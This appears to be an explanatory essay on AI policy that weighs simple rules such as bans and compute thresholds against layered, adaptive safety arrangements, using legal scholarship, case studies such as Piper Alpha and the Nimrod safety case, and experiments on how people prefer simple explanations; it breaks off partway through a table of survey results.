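# Simple rules versus complex, resilient safety arrangements in AI policy

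## Rules, standards and what makes a rule simple

Governments can try to limit the dangers of a technology by prohibiting specific actions in advance, or by setting a goal and leaving officials, firms and courts to decide case by case what satisfies it. Most law mixes the two methods. Current proposals for regulating artificial intelligence range from bans and numerical limits on the size of AI systems to layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning that regulators would revise as they learn.

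People who follow AI policy often think that simple rules win. They expect a ban or a number that anyone can state and check to beat a more complicated arrangement in politics, even where the complicated arrangement would protect people better. Some evidence fits this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, roughly a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. But neglect can have many causes. The view is also hard to test as it stands, because people use both "simple" and "win" to mean several different things.

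### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 60 and a duty to drive safely serve the same purpose. The speed limit is a rule, a legal command in which lawmakers fix in advance what people must or must not do in stated circumstances. The duty to drive safely is a standard, a legal command that sets a goal or a value and leaves what satisfies it to later judgement. A police officer or a court decides afterwards whether someone drove safely, and can take account of the fog, the traffic and the state of the brakes.

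Discretion is an official's or a firm's freedom to make that later judgement about what a command requires in a particular case. A speed limit leaves little discretion, but it relies on speed as a proxy for danger. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing lawmakers care about. A bright line is a rule whose boundary is so sharp that people seldom dispute which side a case falls on, such as the requirement that a US president be at least thirty-five years old.

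*Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (Muchmore 2016) treats rules and standards as the two ends of a continuum, with actual laws in between. Where a law falls depends on how it is applied as well as how it is worded. The First Amendment to the US Constitution opens like a rule, with "Congress shall make no law", but courts generally apply it by weighing free speech against other interests. Similarly, *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite 1995) points out that police enforcing a speed limit of 60 will ignore or merely warn most drivers doing up to about 65, unless the driver is contemptuous or the officer wants a reason to stop the car. The rule applied in practice is therefore vaguer than the written limit, and drivers learn it by experience.

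Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a study for the British government, found that few systems of regulation rely only on goals or only on rules. Regulators who set goals attach guidelines and "safe harbours" (conduct they promise to accept as compliant), and regulators who write rules add exceptions. Decker argues that the balance still matters because it shifts responsibility. The regulator has to get detailed rules right, whereas a firm given a goal has to work out how to achieve it.

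### Four properties that "simple" runs together

Both rules and standards can be simple or complex. People also use "simple" as praise, and tend to apply it to policies they already like. *Complexity and Simplicity in Law*, a review of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's book *Simpler* (2013), criticizes Sunstein for this.

In policy discussions, "simple" can refer to at least four properties. A body of law may have few provisions. Its wording may be precise, so that people agree on what it covers. It may be checkable, meaning that an outsider can establish compliance from the available evidence. And it may take little computation to apply, as when someone has to look up one fact rather than gather and combine twenty. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, treats the extra work of applying a more complex rule as the burden that comes with distinguishing between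 kinds of behaviour that have different consequences.

A law can have some of these properties and lack others. The law professor Colin Diver gives the example "Immorality is prohibited" in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article that much of the later literature builds on. The command has one provision and requires no arithmetic, but it doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids. A one-line ban on "dangerous AI" would have the same problem. A cap on the tonnage of fish a boat may catch is short, precise and requires very little computation, but an inspector on the quay cannot see what the crew did at sea. Diver lists overfishing among the offences that are easy to conceal.

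The most striking evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for them, including one calling for a "homelike environment" and another requiring staff to respect residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected inspectors to apply these inconsistently. To test this, they placed an independent rater alongside the official inspection team in a sample of 50 homes, kept the two sides from discussing the standards, and compared their ratings on a three-point scale (met, action required, urgent action required). The two sides gave identical ratings for the homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after conferring. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

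American inspectors checked most homes against more than a thousand federal and state regulations with far more precise wording. When two teams visited the same 21 homes in Tennessee a day apart, the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who watched inspections in both countries, blame the number of regulations, which was more than anyone could hold in mind. Inspectors formed an overall impression of what was wrong, looked for a regulation under which to cite it, and marked most of the rest as met without reading them. The length of the code gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had added the detail to take discretion away. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one, and had to give the home's managers reasons for each rating.

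The Tennessee and Australian figures are hard to compare directly because the Tennessee figure counts agreement only on violations that the first team cited, while the Australian figures count agreement on every rating, including the favourable ones. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states. Moreover, consistent ratings can still be wrong. The study does support the narrower conclusion that precise wording in each provision does not make a whole code easy to check. Muchmore argues more generally that, past some level, more detail makes the law less certain.

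People who praise simple law sometimes have generality in mind instead. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) illustrates the difference with an old story of a Vermont justice of the peace who heard a suit over a broken churn, found nothing about churns in the statutes and ruled for the defendant. A general rule on damage to property would have covered the churn. The paper's mathematical model shows an advantage of general rules. Each unit of care in an activity costs the person who runs it *c* and brings one unit of benefit, spread evenly over *n* people. That person bears the whole cost but gets only 1/*n* of the benefit, and so lobbies for too little care when the activity has its own rule. When one rule must cover every activity, the same person also wants everyone else to be careful, and the bias disappears. The drawback is that the single rule may be far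 from the best level of care for any given activity.

### Diver's three tests

Diver's own tests cut across the four properties. His main example was the US rule, dating from 1959, that barred pilots from commercial flights once they turned 60. Suppose, he wrote, that the policymaker wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. There are at least three ways to write that down:

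- Nobody may fly a commercial aeroplane after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly one who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one who falls into any disqualifying combination in a set of tables covering age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures.

Diver calls a command transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned shares, accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive difficulty or effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible but does badly on congruence, because it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may keep some who should stop. "Unreasonable risk" stays close to the purpose, but examiners will read it differently, and judging it may require as many inquiries as the tables list. The tables are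 objective and may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

Attempts to fix the rule tend to bring back one of the original faults. If the drafter lets especially fit sixty-year-olds keep flying, someone has to define "especially fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague. An ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. An accurate definition would require the tables again. A pilot's risk depends on many facts. Naming only one leaves out others that matter, naming them all burdens whoever must apply the rule, and naming none leaves the choice to officials.

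Diver also sketched a way to measure the three qualities, in which a sample of people apply the rule to hypothetical cases. How often they agree with one another measures transparency, how often they agree with the rulemaker's intended answers measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. The Australian study came close to measuring transparency this way, and by that measure the vague nursing-home standards were fairly transparent. Training and habit can partly make up for inexact wording. Diver had already noted that if everyone in aviation came to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the standard would be as transparent as the age limit.

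Diver thought different laws call for different degrees of precision. Transparency matters most where violations are harmful and easy to hide, or where officials must process very many cases. Congruence matters most where mistakes are serious, as with executions. He also expected licensing criteria to be vaguer than prohibitions, because a licensing official has to predict the effects of something large and complicated, such as a new competitor's entry into a market, while a prohibition usually concerns an isolated act.

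### Legible to whom

A command or a measure is legible if an outsider, such as an official or a voter, can read and compare it without local knowledge. The term comes from the political scientist James Scott, who used it mainly to criticise states for simplifying what they govern. A legible rule can still be hard to check. For example, hardly anyone can verify compliance with a cap on fishing, even though anyone can read it.

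How simple a rule is also depends on who reads it. A passenger can understand an age limit for pilots but would make little sense of the medical tables, which an airline's doctor would follow easily. Officials often work from instructions the public never sees. Diver distinguishes "external" rules, which an agency addresses to the public, from "internal" rules, which it addresses to its own enforcement staff, and notes that the two sometimes contradict each other.

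Regulated firms are a third kind of reader, and the Australian standards show that they can read a rule very differently from a bystander. Critics who had taken no part in negotiating the standards called them "motherhood statements". But 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them, and when 410 directors rated their own homes, their ratings matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average. They did this soon after an inspection, so some may already have known the verdict. A voter who read the same 31 lines would have learned little about what an inspector would tolerate. So if simple rules succeed because of voters, the public must be able to read them, but if they succeed because of enforcement, only inspectors and firms need to.

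### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Any rule based on a proxy is likely to make both errors to some degree, and moving the boundary usually reduces one but increases the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 pilots are unsafe, and that 60 of those unsafe pilots are among the 200 who are over 60. An age limit of 60 grounds 140 safe pilots (over-inclusion) and leaves 40 unsafe ones flying (under-inclusion). Suppose also that 80 pilots are over 65, 35 of them unsafe. Raising the limit to 65 reduces over-inclusion from 140 to 45 but increases under-inclusion from 40 to 65. The higher limit produces fewer mistakes in total, 110 against 180, but it is not necessarily better. If an unsafe pilot in the air does ten times the harm of a safe pilot on the ground,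 the total harm is 140 + (10 × 40) = 540 with the limit at 60 and 45 + (10 × 65) = 695 with the limit at 65. The two limits are equally harmful when an unsafe pilot in the air does 3.8 times the harm of a safe pilot on the ground.

A standard replaces these errors with errors of judgement. Suppose examiners applying "unreasonable risk" misjudge a share *e* of both safe and unsafe pilots. They ground 900*e* safe pilots and pass 100*e* unsafe ones, for a total loss of 900*e* + (10 × 100*e*) = 1,900*e*. Leaving aside what the examinations cost, this is less than the age limit's 540 if *e* is below about 28 per cent. The choice between the age limit and the standard therefore depends on how closely age tracks risk and how good the examiners are. Regulators may not know either of these things when a technology is unfamiliar.

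AI law relies on the same kind of proxy. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers can use one to identify frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence, without defining capability itself. A threshold can be over-inclusive, covering a harmless large model, or under-inclusive, missing a dangerous small one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric, as well as the number, when circumstances change.

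### Arguments for and against rules

Sunstein's 1995 article *Problems with Rules* sets out the general arguments for and against rules, of which poor fit is only one. Rules save officials from deciding every case afresh and keep irrelevant features of a person, such as religion or looks, out of the decision. They also let people plan and help officials resist pressure. Departures from a rule are visible, which helps the public hold someone to account. Rules also spare people the indignity of depending on an official's favour.

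Sunstein objected that rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should, that circumstances change while the text stays fixed, and that neutral wording can hide bias. Knowing exactly where a rule's boundary lies also helps people who want to obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Decker cites studies that trace the collapse of the American companies Enron and WorldCom partly to accountants who did this with detailed accounting rules. Rules may also hide discretion without removing it, as when police allow drivers an unwritten margin above the speed limit.

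Nuclear power provides examples for both sides. Some of the scholars Decker reviews argue that detailed rules will always be needed as a backstop where conduct could cause widespread catastrophe, such as a reactor accident. But the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, concluded that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons" and that staff training had put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. These positions are compatible, because a plant can need both firm limits and operators who understand the reasons for them. Treating rules and judgement as strict alternatives therefore seems somewhat artificial.

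### Four senses of "win"

The claim that simple rules win can refer to any of four outcomes. A proposal reaches the agenda when politicians, officials and the press treat it as a realistic option. It is enacted when a legislature or agency makes it binding. It is enforced when officials detect violations and respond often enough to change what people do. It survives, in the sense that matters for safety, when it stays in force and still serves its purpose. If an age limit for pilots stayed in law for decades after medicine had made age a poor guide to fitness, only the text of the rule would have survived.

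Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in another. A slogan that gets a ban onto the agenda does not help an inspector find violations. Diver's reasoning even counts against the claim at enactment. He expected legislatures to favour open-ended wording, because agreeing on an exact line gets harder as a rulemaking body has more members and their values diverge more.

American nursing-home law, by contrast, became more detailed, and its history shows why both words in the claim need to be used carefully. According to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, the industry, consumer groups, legislators, scientists and lawyers all pressed for more precise wording, each for their own reasons. Lawmakers repeatedly agreed, splitting broad standards into narrower ones and then splitting those again, until by 1986 there were more than 500 at the federal level alone. The resulting code was too long for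 inspectors to apply consistently.

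## Safety arrangements built from many layers and revised over time

The American nursing-home code was complex without being layered. The same inspectors applied all of its regulations on the same visit, so one hurried team could defeat hundreds of them at once. A resilient arrangement is a set of overlapping safeguards meant to limit harm even when one of them fails or when nobody foresaw the danger. Writers on AI policy use the idea for at least four different things, which a factory that stores chlorine can illustrate:

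- Defence in depth places several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that no single failure is enough. The factory has a strong tank, a gas alarm and a valve that closes automatically.
- Adaptive oversight is regulation designed to change its requirements as evidence comes in. Every three years the regulator reconsiders how much chlorine the factory may store, using records of leaks at similar sites.
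- Under management-based regulation the firm writes its own plan for finding and controlling risks, and the regulator reviews the plan and checks that the firm follows it.
- Societal resilience is preparation outside the factory to absorb harm and recover from it. Hospitals stock the right equipment, and neighbours know when to stay indoors.

An arrangement can have any one of these features without the others. A strict code could permanently require the same three safeguards, which would provide defence in depth without adaptation. A regulator could also revise a single numerical limit every year, and each version would be simple to read.

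### What three layers let through

If three safeguards each miss one danger in ten and their failures are independent, 0.1 per cent of dangers will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Independence means that a danger that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of dangers defeat all three safeguards for a shared reason. Perhaps all three run on one power supply, or the people who designed them never thought of a certain kind of accident. If each safeguard still misses 10 per cent of dangers overall, it must miss about 8.2 per cent of the ordinary ones (8 out of every 98). The share that gets through is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.082³), or about 2.05 per cent, some twenty times more. Out of 1,000 dangers, the two systems would do roughly this:

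| | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguard stops | 900 | 900 |
| Second safeguard stops | 90 | 73 |
| Third safeguard stops | 9 | 6 |
| Get through | 1 | 21 |

An outsider who tests each safeguard separately finds a miss rate of 10 per cent in both systems. Finding the difference requires testing all three safeguards together many times. Even in 100 joint trials, the system with the shared weakness would have about a one in eight chance of showing no failures. That figure assumes that the trials include the shared kind of danger in the right proportion, but the people who design the trials may have the same blind spot as the people who designed the safeguards. The difference would also be slow to appear in actual use, because with five serious dangers a year, the weaker system would fail about once a decade and the stronger one about once in two hundred years.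 A few years without a failure are therefore poor evidence for either system.

This makes layered arrangements hard to defend politically. Supporters of a cap can point to whether firms exceeded a number, while supporters of three safeguards have to argue about how the safeguards might fail together, an engineering judgement that voters must largely take on trust. The third safeguard is especially likely to be cut when budgets are tight. If failures are independent, it stops only 9 dangers in 1,000, so cutting it looks like an easy saving, even though ten times as many dangers would get through without it.

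Adding more layers may not help much either. In the system with the shared weakness, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the number of dangers getting through from about 20.5 to 20.0 per 1,000. A much worse safeguard that missed half of all dangers, but worked on a different principle, would reduce it to about 10.

Failures in real systems are often linked in less obvious ways. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify what she was. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. The car nominally had two layers of protection, but people may well stop paying attention to a machine that usually drives well, so the first layer's good record can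 weaken the second.

### Requirements that change with the evidence

Early regulators of a technology often worry about the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, the authorities feared that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser use this example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* to argue for adaptive oversight. They say governments don't have to choose between acting now on mistaken goals and waiting until the risks are clear, because they can change a regulation after making it. They want regulators to gather evidence continuously and adjust the rules in response.

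Proponents of revising safety arrangements over time acknowledge that regulations are hard to agree on and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. AI makes the resulting delay more harmful. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues point out in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that law changes in small steps while AI develops very fast, so governments may take its risks seriously only once society relies on it too heavily to change course. They also warn that policymakers may instead panic over a new AI function and lock in some of its more dangerous aspects. Among other measures, they propose a global observatory to identify the events and measurements that mark an unacceptable level of risk. Even this adaptive scheme would therefore need some fixed thresholds so that people know when to act.

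Revision also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rules. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act before it had fully come into force. Commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision, and campaigners feared losing protections they had worked hard to get. A regulator may give much the same explanation for weakening a requirement whether the evidence has changed or a powerful industry has complained. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell which happened, whereas they can at least see when a fixed rule has been removed.

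Some scholars want to make complicated law easier to follow without making it shorter. In *Effective Financial Regulation Requires Better Governance, Not More Simplification*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Maria Lucia Passador argues that complexity is how law adapts to changing markets, and that law becomes clear when people can see how its parts fit together. She wants regulators to explain publicly why they need discretion, how they use it and what would make them change course. This would help lawyers and journalists more than voters, because voters would still have to read the explanations.

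### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation for AI to the "guardrails" that politicians often call for. They take guardrails to mean fixed bright-line rules, such as a ban on a technology or a required level of performance. A guardrail suits a road whose course is known, but AI systems have uses ranging from recommending films to screening for cancer, they change often, and regulators usually know less about them than the developers do. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in an AI model. The model may still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may prevent its developer from finding out.

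They propose "leashes" instead. The law would require each firm to document what its AI system is for and how it could fail, adopt procedures to reduce those risks, monitor the results and keep the plan up to date. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. The requirements would be stricter for riskier systems and for firms with a bad record. A firm whose model had leaked sensitive information might have to disclose more test results, or obtain the regulator's approval for its plan. The safety frameworks that some AI companies have written for themselves already resemble such plans.

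Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may merely "go through the motions" and produce plans that change nothing, so they insist on audits. They also cite evidence that requiring firms to plan can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan for preventing it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. Researchers could measure whether those harms declined, but they cannot do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. A regulator would therefore have to judge the quality of the plan itself.

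Leashes and guardrails can also work together. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves, while leaving the developer responsible for finding other dangers. The EU's AI Act also combines the two. It prohibits some uses outright, such as social scoring by governments, and sets out a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

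### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Regulators in several dangerous industries have had to judge plans for preventing rare catastrophes, and many rely on a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Britain already had similar requirements for hazardous sites onshore when an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found poor training, no procedure for handing over between shifts, and a permit system for work on the platform that was inadequate and often ignored, according to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*. His 106 recommendations included requiring safety cases across the British North Sea, with the Health and Safety Executive as the new enforcer.

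The regulations that followed in 1992 required each operator to show that it managed safety adequately and would reduce the risk of major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. They paired this standard with a bright-line rule that nobody could lawfully run an offshore installation after 30 November 1995 without a safety case that the Executive had accepted.

In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the Executive put the cost to industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of its forecast range, and found evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk". This evidence was limited because it came from risk calculations in a small number of the safety cases, not from a fall in accidents. Researchers from Aberdeen University's commercial arm also surveyed 21 companies. Managers generally approved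 of the regime, and nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence, so it is hard to separate the effect of the regulations from that of the disaster and the inquiry.

Many managers found the process too bureaucratic, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Their most common worry was that supporting regulations on fire and explosion would bring back prescriptive rules. One manager thought these would weaken the safety case.

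### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases spread to railways and military aircraft, among other fields. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official Nimrod Review (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books).

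Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later described what went wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave 2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it left 40 per cent of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general had become what he called "paper safety", because they were too long, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were checked by auditors who looked at process and ignored substance.

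The review also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Such an assumption could weaken several checks at once. If the people who write a safety case and the officials who approve it both start from that belief, the second check adds very little to the first.

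Defenders of safety cases can point out that the review blamed bad work and concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them in a different form. He wanted them to be short, written in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and renamed "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, adds that each safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it.

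The same faults had already turned up on the railways, so it is hard to treat Nimrod as a single lapse. Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash heard that operators relied on outside consultants, wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, and faced audits that focused on paperwork. Its reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started. This suggests that the problem comes partly from the safety-case method. Once the law requires an accepted document, people treat the document as a proxy for safety, and the document is easier to improve than the aircraft. A short rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could reach very hot pipes might have done more to protect the Nimrod, although someone would first have had to see the need for it.

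### Anticipation and resilience

Safety cases still depend on people predicting what could go wrong, and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that they could do this well enough. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) distinguishes anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. In a passage that the blogger marhar (2007) reposted, Wildavsky gives forbidding the sale of certain drugs as an example of anticipation, and an inventive drug industry that can respond to new diseases as a source of resilience.

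According to *Risk and Safety*, by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less prediction but a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which people can use on whatever problem arises. The paper argues that resilience is usually the better strategy, and points out that people in rich countries live longer and healthier lives. But rich countries also license drugs and inspect factories, so their good health doesn't show which strategy produced it.

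Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor brought resilience into the AI debate in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues argued that resilience must become central to a broad set of defences. Alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend, is only one of these. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society will need protection whatever the leading developers do.

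*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the argument at greater length. They argue that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A policy that depends on restricting access would therefore have a single point of failure, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They would put more effort into many separate defences, such as finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking access to dangerous materials. Their main precedent is the internet, which people made safer through better software and faster repairs without restricting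 access to computers, though they admit that attackers had the advantage for a while.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why resilience is neglected politically. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government manages badly. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive because a president can impose them alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

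They use "resilience" more broadly than Wildavsky did. Screening DNA orders is meant to prevent a foreseen attack, which he would have called anticipation. IRGC (2018), a guide to resilience for risk managers, similarly distinguishes preparing a system to withstand specific threats from enabling it to recover and adapt afterwards. Much of the disagreement over AI is therefore about whether to put preventive measures at the developer or further along the path to harm.

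### Harm that leaves no second chance

The main objection to relying on resilience is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can try again. Wildavsky accepted part of this objection early on, writing with Weiner in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". If AI could cause harm of that kind, a plan to recover from it would be useless, even if the plan worked well for ordinary accidents.

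A related argument is the precautionary principle. Under the version San Francisco adopted in 2003, officials should not delay protective measures merely because scientists are unsure about a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky objected to the principle because precautions can damage health too, and it lets officials avoid comparing that damage with the damage they hope to prevent. Their objection is a good reason to consider a restriction's drawbacks, but it doesn't explain how a society could learn from a disaster that destroyed its ability to respond.

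Kapoor and Narayanan's more practical reply is that if restrictions on access can delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months, irreversible harm would still be possible afterwards, and a society that had relied on the restrictions would be less ready for it. This is persuasive where a harm requires several further steps, as a biological attack does, because defenders can block those steps. It is weaker where nobody has identified the steps, or where events move too fast for people to intervene. The objection's weight therefore depends on whether AI could cause irreversible harm without smaller failures giving warning first, and on how long a restriction would hold.

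In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators should build in protection now, because removing or repairing AI systems later may cost too much. They warn that AI is becoming essential to power grids, transport and communications, and that as it replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

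## Whether people prefer rules they can easily understand

One explanation for the success of simple rules is that they take less effort to understand, people are more likely to support what they understand easily, and officials respond to that support. For example, almost anyone can understand a ban, but few voters could judge whether three safeguards share a hidden weakness. The explanation fails if any of its three premises is false.

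### The effort of following a rule

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) tested something close to the first premise by paying 275 people, mostly undergraduates, to follow abstract rules. A computer displayed 20 random letters one at a time, and a rule specified which letter to type in response. Each participant tried 14 rules. Oprea then offered them $2 to follow a trivial rule (type the same letter every time) and asked for the smallest payment they would accept to follow each of the 14 rules instead. Someone who asked for $2.90 put the cost of the extra complexity at 90 cents.

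| Rule | Average cost | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type X until B appears, then type Y for good | $0.69 | 1% |
| Type X until B appears, then Y until A appears, then start again | $1.00 | 8% |
| Type X until B has appeared three times, then Y until A appears, then start again | $1.23 | 7% |
| Type X until B appears, then Y until A appears, then X until B appears, then Y until A appears, then start again | $1.79 | 9% |

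Each extra step that participants had to track raised the cost by about 24 cents, or 20 per cent. An extra signal to watch for added about half as much. Most participants made few mistakes (the median was one in 14 rules), so they seem to have paid mainly to avoid effort.

The longest rule in the table always requires the same letters as the $1.00 rule but describes the cycle twice. Participants wanted 79 cents more to follow it, so wordy drafting can make a rule more burdensome without changing what it requires.

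People who followed one rule ten times became faster at it and asked for less money, but the benefit of practice carried over poorly when Oprea changed the letters. If firms learn regulations in a similar way, they will lose some of that benefit with each revision under adaptive oversight, even a small one.

But voters don't have to follow safety rules for AI developers. Oprea measured the burden of carrying out a rule, which would fall on firms and inspectors. The 14 rules in the experiment served no purpose outside the laboratory, and each specified exactly what to type, unlike a standard such as "take reasonable care", which is easy to read but may be hard to apply. The experiment supports the first premise for people who must carry out a rule, but only by analogy for people who vote on one.

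### Simple explanations and easier questions

Psychologists have found a related preference for simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, while two others would cause one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease.

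That choice can be sensible, because catching one disease is usually more likely than catching two. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the 750 aliens in a population had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, 268 had a second disease and 280 had a third. The chance of having the first disease was 50/750, or 6.7 per cent. The chance of having both of the others was (268/750) × (280/750), or 13.3 per cent, which is twice as high.

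Lombrozo estimated that students as a group treated the odds of the simpler explanation as about four times higher than the numbers implied, so they would treat an explanation that was half as likely as the alternative as twice as likely. Even when having two diseases was ten times as likely as having one, more than a third of students chose the single disease.

A further experiment by Lombrozo showed that people can overcome the preference for simple explanations when the numbers unambiguously favour the complex one. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference also depends on how causes and effects are connected, and that it can reverse.

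Claudia Sehl and colleagues at the University of Waterloo asked people about methods for achieving a result as well as explanations, which makes their study more relevant to policy than one about explanations alone. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, the 2,820 participants preferred simple methods when they had no statistics on how common or reliable the causes were. When they had statistics, this preference often shrank and reversed.

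Participants in these experiments didn't have to pay for the chosen method or trust a government to use it, so the experiments are still quite different from a choice between policies. But they do suggest when simplicity should matter most. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so voters have no failure rates to compare for safeguards against one, which resembles the situation in which participants relied most on simplicity.

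Another possible mechanism is attribute substitution, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. Someone who faces a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. For example, a voter who wonders whether a licensing scheme would prevent an AI disaster might instead judge whether it sounds strict.

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, argues that officials tend to regulate a new technology as if it were an older one they already know. For example, Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. AEI sees a similar mistake in treating systems such as ChatGPT like earlier, more predictable kinds of AI.

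But the red flag law is weak evidence for a mental shortcut. According to AEI, horse-drawn carriages already had a right to go fast, so regulators gave the new vehicles the limits they had wanted for carriages. That looks more like a political calculation. Substitution also leads people to familiar rules, which aren't necessarily simple. AEI's other example is the European Union's decision to extend telephone-era rules on network access to broadband, and those rules were not easy to understand.

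### Experiments with policies

Shockley and Fairdosi (2015), in *Power to the People?*, came closest to varying complexity while holding content fixed. They asked Americans about a proposal for their state to adopt three energy technologies. Some read a technical account, in which a biofuel came from the "cellulolysis" of "lignocellulosic materials". Others read that microorganisms would turn plants and waste into fuel, much as fermentation produces alcoholic drinks. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

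| Average answer | Plain wording | Technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Support, first study (198 people) | 5.08 | 4.77 |
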